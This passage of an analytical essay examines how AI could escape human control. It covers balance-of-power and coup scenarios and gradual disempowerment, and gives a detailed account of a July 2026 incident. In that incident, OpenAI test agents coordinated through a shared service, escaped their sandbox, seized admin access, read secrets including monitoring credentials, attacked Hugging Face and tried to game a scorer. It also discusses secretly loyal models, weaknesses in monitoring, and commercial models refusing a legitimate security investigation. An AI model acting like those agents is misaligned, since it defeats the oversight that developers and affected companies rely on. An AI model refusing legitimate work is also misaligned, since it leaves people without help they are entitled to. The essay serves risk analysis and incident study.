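The defenders would probably have more compute, too. Even if hostile copies controlled all of OpenAI's compute, which was 10–15% of the world's total at the end of 2025, everyone else would still have roughly six to nine times as much. The defenders would also have the police, the courts and the factories that make new chips.

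Drexler thinks defenders should use that advantage early. A critic asked how people could use weak AI systems to prevent disaster when much stronger ones arrived six months later. Drexler replied that even limited systems could help with engineering, planning and simulated attacks, so people could build strong defences first and restrict the resources available to a later adversary. His January 2025 article in *AI Prospects*, "AI Safety Without Trusting AI", starts from the premise that making AI safe will take advanced AI.

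But some of the compute that other people own could end up helping the attackers. Much of it may run the same few models, and if the hostile aim is in a model's weights, the copies that customers use have it too. If the attackers started with 10–15% of the world's compute, they would match the defenders after gaining a little over 40% of the rest. One very popular model could be running on that much.

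Defenders might hesitate to use the AI systems that remained loyal. Grace counts distrust as a handicap for AI systems that want power, since people will often prefer a worse tool they understand. The same distrust would slow a security team that had just found one model working against its owner and had to decide whether to rely on another. The attackers could also have a better model, because a developer's newest model is often more capable than anything its customers have, and copies inside the company would have access to it first.

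The balance argument therefore needs several independently trained models of similar ability, held by people prepared to use them. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, by the research group Forethought, proposes spreading data centres and essential parts of the chip supply chain across democratic countries, and keeping the most advanced AI available to many parties. Both measures would help meet this need. But the more independent chip owners there are, the more of them have to agree before anyone can cut off a population's supplies, so measures that strengthen the balance argument can weaken the argument from dependence.

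Relying on a balance of power would look like a mistake if a population of copies with less compute than its defenders, and no better model, held out even though the defenders knew about it and were using AI systems of their own. If the copies won because their model was much better, that would instead show that there had been no balance. It would be more worrying than a single defeat if the defenders' AI systems refused to act against the copies or warned them, because adding more such systems would not help.

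### Present safety and limited ability

In October 2026, three METR researchers assessed Anthropic's claim that the risk of catastrophe from misalignment (models having aims or habits that their developer did not intend) was low as of July 2026. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right, mainly because its models were not yet capable enough to cause a catastrophe. They gave less credit to the company's safeguards and to its efforts to train good behaviour (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*).

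But Jurkovic and colleagues called Anthropic's evidence "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that the company's methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version made them think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Their review was also fairly light, relying entirely on Anthropic's internal report. Anthropic could veto publication, although it removed nothing.

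Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) also starts with ability, arguing that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, roughly the ability to do serious harm without anyone noticing. Anthropic considers it very unlikely that a model has severe misalignment that is both hidden and present in all situations, which is the case closest to a population of copies with one hostile objective. If such a model did exist, Anthropic considers it only "somewhat likely" that its safeguards would prevent a catastrophe. Its argument therefore depends heavily on the models lacking either the aim or the ability.

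A lack of ability protects people only until somebody trains a more capable model. Next year's copies will still need electricity, but they may be able to do things July's copies could not. Anthropic says its analysis is limited partly because abilities and tendencies might change suddenly as models grow, and because models might already be better at covert action than it believes.

METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which drew on extensive private data, suggests that the change may not be far off. METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models of 15 July was low, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold for AI that automates research and development, including work on better AI. If they have, the limits that make them safe today may not last as long as past progress would suggest.

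People might not notice when those limits disappear. Kinniment and colleagues found in November that the abilities most relevant to AI research are getting harder to measure as they improve. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that nobody can confidently put an upper bound on the risk of losing control, even for the next few months. Companies publish scores on tests of good behaviour, but it is hard to tell whether training has improved a model's behaviour in general or only on the tests.

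METR published its two reviews about three and four months after the date of the models they covered. By METR's recent estimates, the length of task that the best models can finish has been doubling about every four months, so newer models had probably overtaken the reviewed ones by publication.

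## The case that control turns on who commands the copies and who depends on them

People could lose control even if every copy stops when its off switch is used. Whoever holds the switch might be using the copies to take power from everyone else. Or many people might hold switches but be unwilling to use them, because a company or country that stopped its AI workers would fall behind those that didn't.

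### Rulers have needed willing helpers

In about 1550, the French lawyer Étienne de La Boétie asked in *The Discourse of Voluntary Servitude* how whole nations could suffer under one tyrant who "has no other power than the power they give him". He thought the majority could end a tyranny by withdrawing their consent. He also described a pyramid of people who benefit from their access to the ruler, which helps to explain why majorities so rarely withdraw it.

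David Hume made a similar argument two centuries later in *Of the First Principles of Government*. The governed always have more force than their governors, so every government, however despotic, rests on opinion. A sultan might drive unarmed subjects like animals, but he had to win over his own guards. So a ruler can do without the goodwill of the population as long as the guards are willing, and if the guards were machines, he would not need to win them over either.

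Soldiers and officials often refuse orders quietly. A soldier can arrive late or aim high, and an official can lose a file or call a journalist. The ruler doesn't know in advance who will do this, so some orders are too risky to give. In an interview with Harvard's Belfer Center, the political scientist Erica Chenoweth gave the example of Serbia in 2000. Slobodan Milošević falsely claimed to have won an election, the opposition went to Belgrade to protest, and the security forces shifted their loyalty at the critical moment. Chenoweth thinks the size of a protest matters because it can provoke shifts like this.

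Data that Chenoweth and Maria Stephan collected on 323 violent and nonviolent campaigns between 1900 and 2006 overturned Chenoweth's expectation that only violence achieves major political change, according to the Harvard Gazette's *Why nonviolent resistance beats violent force in effecting social, political change* (2019). In *Why Civil Resistance Works* (2008), Chenoweth and Stephan argue that nonviolent campaigns are better than armed ones at getting a regime's supporters to change sides. Across more than 100 campaigns of civil resistance, they found that defections by security forces "dramatically increase" the chance of success, as Chenoweth wrote in *Changing sides doesn't always make for transformation* (2017), published by Dawson College.

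Some of this association probably arises because soldiers have more reason to desert a ruler who already looks likely to lose. As the article's title suggests, a defection may also replace one part of a regime with another without changing much else. Still, rulers who lose their armed helpers are in serious trouble, which fits La Boétie's and Hume's claim fairly well.

One way rulers have made refusal rarer is by dividing the security forces into specialised bodies. The Peace Science Digest describes research in which the likelihood of defection in an average country was 76% when this division was minimal and 14% when it was moderate. So a ruler can weaken the protection that human refusal provides without using AI. But even a well-divided force consists of people, and a 14% chance of defection is still a risk that a ruler has to consider.

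### AI workers who would not refuse

Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025) argue in *AI-enabled coups* that AI could remove the need for willing helpers. They consider systems that surpass the best human experts at tasks useful for seizing power, such as designing weapons, planning strategy and breaking into computers. They see leaders of AI projects, heads of state and military officials as the most likely plotters, and think a coup could succeed even in an established democracy.

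AI systems could be openly loyal to one person. A head of state could insist that military robots put his or her commands first, regardless of the written law, and competition with other countries could push the government to deploy the robots before anyone built adequate safeguards. AI systems in civilian offices could handle surveillance, censorship and propaganda. Strikes and civil disobedience would achieve little if AI workers could do the strikers' jobs. The new ruler could even replace the people who had supported the coup with AI, and so would no longer need La Boétie's pyramid of supporters.

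The loyalty could also be secret. The chief executive of an AI company could have its AI workforce train the next model to serve the chief executive while appearing to serve the public. That model would help build its successor and pass on the loyalty, until the army was running systems with the same hidden aim. Davidson and colleagues note that researchers have already built "sleeper agents", models that hide a goal until they can act on it. These laboratory demonstrations show that a hidden loyalty is possible, but not that it would survive a determined inspection.

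Copying makes this kind of conspiracy much easier than a human one. Human plotters have to recruit members one at a time, and anyone they approach may report them. If a loyalty is in a model's weights, every copy shares it, so nobody has to be recruited and no copy has to betray an earlier loyalty.

The plotters might also have AI that nobody else can use. Only a few organisations develop the most capable models, and rising costs or a government takeover could reduce the number further. Once AI does most of the research, the leading project could widen its lead over its rivals. The project's head might then restrict the best model to a handful of people, citing security, and ask it for military plans or legal loopholes. AI would be doing the work of employees who might have exposed the plan.

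A coup can succeed without control of every soldier or robot. Davidson and colleagues point out that past coups have succeeded with a few battalions when the plotters could keep other forces from intervening. In their fictional example, the head of a US government AI project replaces its researchers with AI systems that answer only to him. He has them build a secret loyalty to him into all later models, and the army buys drones and tanks that run on those models. When he disagrees with the president about a war, the robots surround the White House, and the generals can't call them off because the robots obey only him.

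The story depends on armed forces having handed much of their work to AI, and that handover may take far longer than building the AI. Plotters who instead hacked into military robots would still need the army to have useful robots. Until then, human soldiers can refuse orders, although a leader with much better advice and propaganda might persuade more of them to obey.

### Rivals and refusing machines as protection

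Jan Kulveit, an AI researcher who worries more about a gradual loss of control, has suggested that a personal takeover would meet strong resistance. If the US government's AI systems obeyed the president personally, the republic would have become a dictatorship, and Kulveit expects the state and its citizens to fight that. Courts, generals, rival companies and other governments all have reason to object.

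This is a good objection to open loyalty, since a president who asks for it gives everyone a warning. It is weaker against hidden loyalty, because there is nothing to fight until the systems act. Davidson and colleagues do treat rivals as an important check. They consider the risk greatest when one project is far ahead, and they hope that powerful people who don't know who would win such a contest will agree on safeguards now and keep each other in check. They admit that a leader could remove many safeguards on the way to power. But no leader could remove all of them alone, and some may never consider a coup unless an easy opportunity appears.

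AI systems themselves could also refuse. A commenter on *AI-enabled coups* proposed training models to have some idea of a good purpose and to resist attempts to subvert it. Companies would also have to stop making "helpful-only" models, versions that lack the usual refusals and are built for testing and internal work. A reply called this plausible. Companies could train models that are very useful internally but still refuse some requests, make special versions only for particular tests, and delete the weights afterwards.

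However, retraining could remove an AI's refusal to follow unlawful orders. The person most able to stage a coup may also be able to order a new version that obeys, whereas a human army is harder to retrain quickly. Refusing unlawful orders also protects people only while the law is worth enforcing. *The many paths to permanent disempowerment*, a 2025 research summary written under the supervision of several of Kulveit's co-authors, warns that law-following AI could entrench a ruler who has already rewritten the law. Researchers can separately test how reliably current models refuse unlawful orders.

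Another commenter argued that preventing human coups might not be desirable if an AI takeover would be ten times as bad, because a successful coup might end the race that makes an AI takeover likely. Someone replied that the leader of a coup must trust AI systems to seize power and can't ask many people to watch them, because most people oppose the plan. Any systems with aims of their own would therefore have an unusually good chance to keep the power. If they handed it over, their training had probably gone well, and an AI takeover was already less likely. This seems to me a good reason not to welcome a coup, but it doesn't show that every measure against coups also makes an AI takeover less likely.

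### Institutions that no longer need people

The other argument, made by Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), is that people could permanently lose their influence even if AI improves slowly and no AI system seeks power. They think economies, governments and cultures serve people fairly well mainly because these systems need people. People exert control visibly by voting and shopping, and less visibly because companies need workers, governments need taxpayers and soldiers, and ideas need people to spread them.

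In the United States, consumers account for about 70% of spending, and for over a century about 60% of national income has gone to labour. People therefore do most of the work and largely decide what the work is for. If AI systems did the work instead, people would lose their wages and the power to strike. Unless somebody redistributed the proceeds, they would also lose much of their influence as customers.

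Governments could change in a similar way. Political scientists use the term "rentier state" for a country that lives mostly on income such as oil revenue. Its rulers don't need much tax from their citizens and can buy the loyalty of the elite and the army, so they have less reason to listen to anyone else. Kulveit and colleagues expect a government that lives on taxes from AI companies to face the same temptation. It would also have less need for educated workers and motivated soldiers, which historically gave states a reason to build schools and extend political rights. If AI systems also replaced police officers and officials, even just to save money, the government would no longer face the risk that worried earlier rulers, that these people might refuse orders.

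Competition makes an off switch hard to use. *The many paths to permanent disempowerment* assumes that researchers know how to build AI systems that shut down when asked and never try to prevent it, and describes eight ways people could lose control anyway. In one of them, organisations that ever switch off their AI lose to organisations that never do. Suppose two companies start at the same size, and one grows by 10% a year while the other stops its agents often enough to grow by only 5%. The first company is about 2.5 times as large as the second after 20 years, and about 10 times as large after 50. These growth rates are made up, but they show how a modest difference in annual growth could push careful owners aside without anyone disabling a switch.

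The owners might all prefer that everyone pause, but each would do best if the others paused and it carried on, which game theorists call a prisoner's dilemma. Owners are more likely to escape it if they deal with each other repeatedly, because each can then punish a rival that breaks an agreement. But if cheating once gives an owner a permanent lead, the others may never get a chance to punish it.

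Kulveit and colleagues distinguish a relative loss of influence, in which people stay comfortable but decide less and less, from an absolute one, in which they struggle to get food or energy because AI activities outbid them. The relative loss follows much more directly from the argument. The absolute loss also requires that people cannot get even a small share of a very rich economy.

### Who exactly would lose control

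Tom Davidson, who co-wrote the argument about coups, makes the most detailed objections to gradual disempowerment in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*. He accepts that wages may disappear but notes that people would still own the companies, land and chips. If AI systems earn no wages, all the income goes to those owners, and governments could tax any wages the systems did earn. Owners could also have AI systems invest for them. He therefore expects wealth to become much more concentrated among people, with none transferred to AI.

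In reply, Kulveit argued that ownership depends on a state that enforces it, so people without wages would rely more heavily on the state. Davidson asked why, since property already depends entirely on the state. Another participant answered that someone who loses their savings but can still work won't starve, whereas a pensioner who loses their pension might. That answer seems convincing, because even if ownership is no less secure than before, losing it would be much worse for people without wages.

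Davidson also doubts that political leaders and the heads of AI companies would lose power. Perhaps a few dozen people control the leading governments and companies. If their AI systems were honest, they would be warned, and a group that small could probably reach an agreement. He thinks they would meet often enough for cooperation to be stable. He guesses that, if researchers solve the technical problem of making AI do what people intend, a future in which everybody loses power is about ten times less likely than either extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI.

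Kulveit thinks this misunderstands how large institutions work. The person nominally in charge often serves the institution more than it serves them, and its AI systems may serve the institution too. The British tax authority still collects money in the king's name, but the king has almost no say in how much it collects or where the money goes. In a related example, David Duvenaud, a co-author of *Gradual Disempowerment*, told Robert Wiblin in an interview that the English aristocracy owned the land and had the political connections before the Industrial Revolution, yet mostly missed out on the wealth it created.

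The history of kings is weaker evidence than it first appears that power can be lost quietly. A commenter on Davidson's post objected that Charles I and Louis XVI both resisted and were executed, and that later British kings gave up their powers with those examples in mind. That looks more like a violent takeover followed by surrenders. The aristocracy is a better example, since factory owners overtook the landowners without anyone having to defeat them.

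Another co-author suggested that leaders might knowingly accept a bad bargain, such as being rich and powerful for a hundred years and then letting their AI do as it pleases. Others would feel pressure to accept similar bargains to keep up. Even leaders who wanted to cooperate might fail to agree on how to divide the gains.

For most people, this dispute matters less than it seems. Davidson accepts that a small number of owners and officials may end up with nearly all the power, and he values *Gradual Disempowerment* for showing how this could happen without anyone deliberately seizing it. Everyone outside that group would then lose any say over the copies, whether or not its members kept theirs.

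### Acting before the leverage is gone

A slow danger gives people time to respond. Davidson argues that voters and governments will understand gradual disempowerment much better once it begins, and will have powerful AI to help them. He considers coups and AI takeovers more urgent because they may become obvious only when it is too late. Legislators could tax AI companies, give every citizen a share of the proceeds to invest, and allow people to spend only the returns. Citizens would then have an income that didn't depend on a new political decision each year.

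Kulveit expects such answers to move the problem to another part of society. In *Gradual disempowerment, shell games and flinches*, he argues that people who study one part of society tend to rely on another part to fix its problems. States can regulate the economy and culture can influence states, but all three would depend less on people at the same time. If the state pays everyone's income, citizens become more dependent on a state that needs them less. Davidson's proposal for lasting investments reduces this dependence, although a later government could still change the law.

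Timing may be a bigger difficulty. *Gradual Disempowerment* includes a simple economic model in which wages rise while AI takes over more tasks, then collapse before it has taken over all of them. In such an economy, voters would feel they were doing well while they had the most leverage, so they wouldn't want to use it until most of it was gone. The model is only an illustration, but it is a good reason to track how much governments and companies need people, rather than wait for wages to fall.

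*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises the mechanisms in this kind of scenario and notes that they all assume technological progress will continue uninterrupted as humans lose influence. If mass unemployment led to riots, boycotts or a change of government, these might interrupt that progress. The interruption would help people only if it came while they could still disrupt something that mattered.

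A further objection is that the public doesn't have this control now. A commenter on *The many paths to permanent disempowerment* pointed out that even a majority of citizens in a liberal democracy can't reliably make a company turn off a particular data centre, because laws and procedures protect the company. This makes "losing control" a vaguer idea than it sounds. But a majority today can elect a government that changes the law, and that government still needs people to carry out its decisions.

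### Agents that obey and agents that refuse

The two arguments lead to different conclusions about what kind of agent would be safest. Agents should accept instructions and stop when told if the main danger is that people can't correct or withdraw AI systems, but some should refuse orders if the main danger is a coup. Kulveit and colleagues write that AI officials appeal to governments partly because they don't challenge authority out of personal conviction, which La Boétie would see as the problem with them.

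Agents that refuse orders restore some of the resistance that human helpers provided, but not the variety of human judgment. Among ten thousand soldiers, a few will usually object, whereas ten thousand copies may all refuse or all comply. In July, none of OpenAI's agents reported the others to the company's staff. If the copies share a mistaken idea of what is lawful, they may obstruct a legitimate government as firmly as they would a plotter.

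An AI whose values lead it to resist a plotter may also resist everyone else. In the discussion of *AI-enabled coups*, one commenter wanted people to be able to adjust any AI system, because values that turned out to be terrible might otherwise be permanent. A second replied that some values are necessary, and compared them to training a model not to help build a bomb. But the second commenter conceded that this training becomes riskier as models get more capable and have to resist more elaborate attempts at subversion. An agent that learns to distrust its commander might mistake a shutdown for such an attempt.

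A possible compromise is for agents to obey every order to stop but not every order to act, like conscientious objectors who refuse to fight but don't obstruct the army. This would work fairly well against a leader who needs the agents to do something, such as arrest opponents. It would work much less well against a leader who could replace the refusing agents with obedient ones, or who could win by halting the agents that defend everybody else. So it matters who may order agents to stop and who may start replacements.

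The remedies also conflict in other ways. Having several rival AI developers makes it harder for one person to gain exclusive access to the best model, but it also puts any developer that pauses at a disadvantage. Davidson says a small group of leaders could agree on a pause more easily, but he and his co-authors fear that a small group with exclusive access could stage a coup. Taxing and regulating AI would protect people's incomes but make control of the state more valuable.

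Some measures avoid most of these conflicts. Davidson and colleagues recommend auditing models for hidden loyalties, being open about what they can do, monitoring their activity and preventing insiders from tampering with training. These measures would help detect a model that served either a human plotter or its own aims, but they wouldn't do much about competition. Kulveit and colleagues regard rules that limit AI's influence as mostly stopgaps. They argue that companies have more reason to evade a rule the more profit it costs them, and that a country that keeps people in charge may lose ground to one that doesn't.

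## Would the copies be noticed and halted in time?

In the July 2026 incident, OpenAI could end any of the agents' runs, but 69 days passed between the first note that one agent left for another and a full halt. The halt itself took very little of that time. For most of the 69 days, people at OpenAI had already seen signs of what the agents were doing.

### Early signs in May and June

On 12 May, during a training run, an agent needed a file that was missing from its task. It guessed that another agent might have it and left a request on an internal software service that agents used to install programs. OpenAI had given agents in many runs the same password to this service, so they could see what the others stored there. Agents had been leaving stray files on it since 20 April, but this was the first message. By the next day, other agents had found such notes and were adding their own.

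By 26 May, agents had also used the service to reach the internet, although OpenAI had meant to block their access. Around the same time, an internal team saw an agent using the message board and noticed several cases of forbidden internet access. OpenAI now accepts that it should have responded sooner to some of the early signals.

The next warning came on 27 June, when a security tool detected something scanning OpenAI's research network. Responders traced the scan to a test of AI agents' hacking ability and found that the agents were using the software service as a message board and a way into other parts of the network. The staff on call nevertheless advised that there was no need to stop the test.

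In hindsight, this was the worst decision of the episode, because the responders had identified the two things that made the later attack possible. But OpenAI had asked these agents to break into software as part of the test, so an alert about agents behaving like hackers may have looked like a sign that the test was working. The responders also seem to have missed that agents had taken administrator control of the service the evening before.

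### A repair that lasted two days

Late on 4 July, the agents' heavy traffic caused an outage of the software service. On 5 July, responders investigated and found an administrator account that no employee had created, along with other signs of a takeover. They took the service offline and had a rebuilt version running early the next morning. They also closed the route agents had used to become administrators and reported the flaw to the software's maker.

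The leaders of this response did not know about the message board or understand why the messages mattered, although colleagues had seen the board in May and the on-call staff had identified it only eight days earlier. The leaders therefore treated the incident as a compromised server, and the tests resumed on 7 July.

The repair worked at first, and on 6 July the rebuilt service rejected three attempts to reach outside websites. The earliest agents that METR studied started at about 21:00 UTC on 7 July, and about three hours later agents reached a public website. By the following afternoon, they had a new message board.

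### Two investigations of one attack

One of OpenAI's agents first obtained internal data from a Hugging Face server at 04:38 UTC on Saturday 11 July. By that afternoon, agents were running their own commands on Hugging Face's machines, and by early Sunday they had administrator-level access to several of its computing clusters.

Then many of the agents suddenly stopped, at about 01:30 on 12 July by METR's estimate. METR found that all eleven of the attack's main coordinators were no longer running by early that day. The cause is still unknown. METR's investigators think something outside the agents' control probably stopped them, because so many ended together and none had discussed when their budgets would run out. OpenAI had not yet noticed the attack, so the stoppage was not a response to it.

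Activity fell sharply afterwards. According to noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*, Hugging Face counted 7,677 actions by the agents on 11 July, 3,892 on 12 July and 1,130 on 13 July. METR thinks disappointment also contributed, since the agents had found little that would help them fool the scorer. On 13 July, Hugging Face locked out the remaining agents. At least one mistook the lockout for an overloaded server and decided to wait. The group had already lost its coordinators and much of its reason to be there, so Hugging Face's success is weak evidence that a defender could evict such a group at full strength.

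Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, credits the detection to an AI system that sorts security alerts and had linked several of them. The staff first tried to analyse a log of more than 17,000 events with commercial AI models, but these refused because their safety filters could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. The staff then switched to an open-weight model on their own machines and did in hours what would usually take days.

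They still did not know whose agents had attacked them. They thought the agents might be running on a commercial model whose safeguards somebody had bypassed, or on an open-weight one. The difference matters for stopping an ongoing attack, because a company can cut off access to its own model but nobody can withdraw an open-weight model.

On 17 July, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a worried customer to ask whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data. OpenAI's own agents were still active and had turned back to its research network.

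OpenAI's security tool raised another alert at 12:03 UTC on 19 July, this time about unusual use of credentials. Responders began stopping the tests at 17:37, five and a half hours later. In the meantime, agents read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the security monitoring tool itself, and gained full control of a research cluster. Early on 20 July, responders removed 22 administrator accounts that agents had created, and disabled 311 storage areas that the agents had used for messages. By the end of that day, nobody at OpenAI could launch the test again.

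Also on 20 July, responders found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files and asked Hugging Face to revoke them. Hugging Face had already revoked two because its attacker had used them. Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, identifies this as the moment when OpenAI discovered that it was responsible. The name of an OpenAI server had also turned up in Hugging Face's investigation, so each company had held part of the evidence for a week after the lockout, though it is unclear when Hugging Face's staff recognised the name.

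OpenAI disclosed its role on 21 July, but its understanding was still incomplete. That first account (OpenAI, 2026) described models fixated on finding the answers to a test and did not mention the message board. METR later concluded that the agents were mainly trying to learn how the scorer worked.

Finding every version of the model took longer than stopping the tests. By 23 July, staff had reported shutting down all work involving its family of models and locking down the weights. On 25 July, OpenAI stopped all training and use of the model and of others derived from it. On 29 July, staff found one more checkpoint (a saved version of a model's weights) that was still getting a little traffic, and shut it down too. OpenAI controlled its own machines and was actively looking, yet it needed ten days to find every running version of one family of models. Cotra's hidden deployment would be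 harder to find because the copies would be trying to avoid detection.

### Where the 69 days went

The delays differ considerably depending on which warning one counts from. The last column shows the number of days from each warning to 20 July, when OpenAI had both stopped the test and blocked new launches.

| Date | What people at OpenAI noticed | What they did | Days to full halt |
|---|---|---|---|
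| 12 May | Nothing | Nothing | 69 |
| About 26 May | The message board and forbidden internet access | Nothing that the leaders of the July response knew about | 55 |
| 27 June | A network scan, which they traced to the agents | Let the test continue | 23 |
| 5 July | A takeover of the software service | Repaired the service and resumed testing | 15 |
| 19 July | Unusual use of credentials, which they traced to the agents | Stopped the test | 1 |

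About 14 of the 69 days passed before anyone at OpenAI saw the board. Another 54 passed before the last alert, and the halt took about one more. So most of the time went on recognising that separate oddities were part of one serious problem and getting that conclusion to someone who would act on it.

I doubt stopping the test on 27 June would have been enough. OpenAI paused its hacking tests in early July, and the agents were cooperating again within a day of the restart. An earlier halt would have helped only if staff had used the time to find out what the agents were doing and why.

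The problem was hard to catch partly because it did not clearly belong to any one team. OpenAI notes that this sort of behaviour does not fit neatly into the usual categories of safety or security incident. A security engineer who traces a scan to an approved test may conclude that there is no intruder, and a researcher who sees an agent cheating may treat it as an ordinary training flaw. Each conclusion is reasonable on its own, but someone needed both pieces of information to see that agents were cooperating across tests and escaping their sandboxes.

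Weekends may also have slowed the response. The alerts of 27 June, 5 July and 19 July all came at weekends, as did the worst of the attack on Hugging Face. Neither company blames this for its delays, but Hugging Face has since improved its alerts so that a serious one reaches a responder within minutes on any day.

A better-prepared company should do better than 69 days, because OpenAI had AI monitors that read models' reasoning but was not running them on these tests. In a similar incident, the UK AI Security Institute accidentally gave a model an impossible hacking test. The model ran code on an outside service to try to get into the institute's testing systems, which set off a security alert before it did any damage. But one model making one conspicuous attempt is easier to catch than hundreds of agents working through a service they had permission to use.

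Other agents could also be much harder to notice. The July agents made little effort to hide from staff, and the outage that led to the first proper investigation happened only because they sent so much traffic. Agents that wanted to stay hidden could have sent less.

### What the agents left behind

The July agents passed their work on to later ones. On 9 July, the agent that had started the main message board was running low on budget when a new agent arrived with the same task and a far larger budget. The older agent compressed its notes and gave them to the new one, which went on to direct much of the group's work. Other agents left small programs that kept sending information to the board after the agents had finished.

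On 19 July, in a separate test, agents running a different OpenAI model found key material and code that earlier agents had left on the software service, and used them to regain administrator control. They could make new credentials at any time, so they didn't need to have taken part in the earlier attack or to keep a program running in secret.

Counting copies is therefore a poor way to judge whether defenders are winning. If they shut down every copy but leave the notes and the keys, the next group can start almost where the last one stopped. The July agents had also stored files with outside companies, so OpenAI could not clean up everything by wiping its own machines. After the second takeover, it rebuilt the compromised cluster along with its database and storage, and later removed the software service from that research environment.

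The model behind most of the attack had trained while the first message board existed. In training, OpenAI's models had sometimes been rewarded after using improvised channels like this one, which strengthened the habit. Wiping the board on 6 July deleted the messages, but the agents that started the next day already had a tendency, stored in the weights, to look for a new board. The shutdown therefore had to include locking down the weights, even after every agent had stopped.

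### Thirty minutes to rule out a false alarm

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) sets out new rules for monitoring and response. Detectors inspect a model's internal activity at every token and pass anything suspicious to more capable AI investigators, which examine the model's actions and any available reasoning. OpenAI aims to send an alert within 30 minutes after the system flags a concern. If the concern is a likely breach of a critical security boundary, the alert goes to the safety, security and research teams, who have 30 minutes to confirm that it is a false alarm. If they can't, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity.

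On 27 June, the responders let the test continue because they saw no need to stop it. Under the new rule, they could have continued only by showing that the alert was mistaken, but the alert was correct. On 19 July, a 30-minute limit from the first alert would have required a pause by 12:33, about two hours before the agents read the stored secrets.

Both examples assume that the alert would have received the highest priority, but a network scan during a hacking test might not have. Responders also need to know what to pause, and on 19 July they connected the alert to the hacking test only after some investigation. OpenAI is building tools that can halt all runs of a given test or type of agent at once, which should help.

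False alarms could weaken the rule. The July tests launched tens of thousands of agents. If a monitor wrongly gave its highest alert for one agent in a thousand, staff would get dozens of false alarms from tests of that size. They might start dismissing alerts too quickly, or the company might raise the threshold to keep its research moving. OpenAI wants to end runs automatically if nobody answers an alert, and eventually to make shutdown fully automatic in severe cases. That would solve the problem of slow responses, but frequent false alarms would then be even more disruptive.

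OpenAI says its present monitoring system would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. That is plenty of time under a 30-minute rule, but the alert would have made no difference if the people receiving it had reached the same judgment as the staff on 27 June. The estimate is also somewhat optimistic, because OpenAI improved its monitors' ability to catch this kind of behaviour after studying the incident. The next group of agents may do something the monitors were not tuned to find.

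The monitors also had an advantage in July because the agents wrote openly in their reasoning about deceiving the scorer. Later models may be harder to monitor. The UK AI Security Institute's *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?* draws on 25 expert interviews to examine how oversight could get worse as models become more capable.

The new monitoring covers all reinforcement learning and all tests that involve tools, for models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. For Astra, a later model that OpenAI thinks may have critical hacking ability, it covers every use that involves tools. OpenAI estimates that the monitoring takes roughly 20% as much computation as running the models it monitors. A company under commercial pressure might be tempted to monitor less, especially on internal tests that look routine, as the July tests did.

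OpenAI also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the models it was preparing for release, and in late August its largest planned training run was still on hold. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that OpenAI had never paused development over safety before. OpenAI told reporters that the new safeguards were not a direct reaction to the Hugging Face attack, although the attack had made them more urgent; the other reason was its concerns about Astra.

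Some of the changes are meant to make agents less likely to need stopping. OpenAI is rewarding models in training for recognising a broken task and either asking for clarification or stopping safely. In early experiments, the instructions and software from its public products made agents more than 100 times less likely to break into infrastructure during the same hacking test. OpenAI had left such protections off in July to measure the models' full ability. According to Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026), researchers think better security controls alone will not prevent similar incidents as agents improve.

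### When nobody knows whose agents they are

OpenAI could end the July attack once it knew that the agents were its own. The research organisation RAND used an exercise called Robot Insurgency to explore what a government would do without that knowledge. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) reports on four runs of the exercise. Participants played members of the Principals Committee of the US National Security Council, the senior officials who advise the president in a crisis. In a meeting led by a simulated national security adviser, they had to work out what a global cyberattack by rogue AI agents meant for the country, discuss options prepared by their staffs and recommend a response.

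They struggled most with attribution. They wanted very different and incompatible responses depending on whether they believed China, terrorists or a rogue AI agent was behind the attack. A government that blames a rival may want to threaten or punish it. But if the attacker is a population of copies running in many countries, the government may need that rival's help to shut them down, and having already retaliated would make that help harder to get.

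According to a newsletter summary, *FP! Week In Review, Briefly #12*, the attack in the scenario kills dozens of people and cripples US infrastructure, and intelligence agencies take a week to conclude that self-replicating AI software is responsible. The participants then moved from retaliation towards containment and cooperation, even with rivals, but had trouble imagining how they would shut down the affected networks.

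A week's delay is realistic. In July, nine days passed between the first breach at Hugging Face and the discovery that the agents were OpenAI's. The two companies had no reason to be hostile, and they settled the question by comparing a few credentials. Rival governments would be slower to share such evidence and less likely to believe it.

Many participants in RAND's exercise thought present capabilities were not enough to deal with such an attack. They thought an effective response might be nearly impossible if a rogue agent was behind it, because the agents had spread so widely. That second judgment deserves less weight, since RAND's scenario assumed how far the agents had spread. The exercise is better evidence about how officials make decisions under uncertainty than about whether copies could get into so many systems.

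In more recent exercises, the attackers were human criminals. *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes sessions in Germany, the Netherlands and France, each with 15 to 20 senior officials playing cabinet members. In the scenario, criminals were exploiting a fictional government-backed AI model. Officials facing that crisis have people to identify and arrest, whereas RAND's players had to respond to software that nobody was directing.

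RAND's participants wanted three things in place before a crisis: rapid analysis of AI and cyber incidents, more resilient infrastructure and a detailed response plan. The July incident gives some support to the calls for rapid analysis and a detailed plan. Hugging Face did not have a suitable AI model ready for its analysis and lost time with models that refused to help. OpenAI had an incident response plan but is only now specifying which teams must respond when agents misbehave.

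## Would the copies act as one?

Copies would be easier to stop if they quarrelled, lost interest or told someone what the others were doing. The July agents are the best evidence so far on whether copies do this. Hundreds of them worked together for days, and outside investigators later studied their messages and much of their reasoning.

### What the investigators could see

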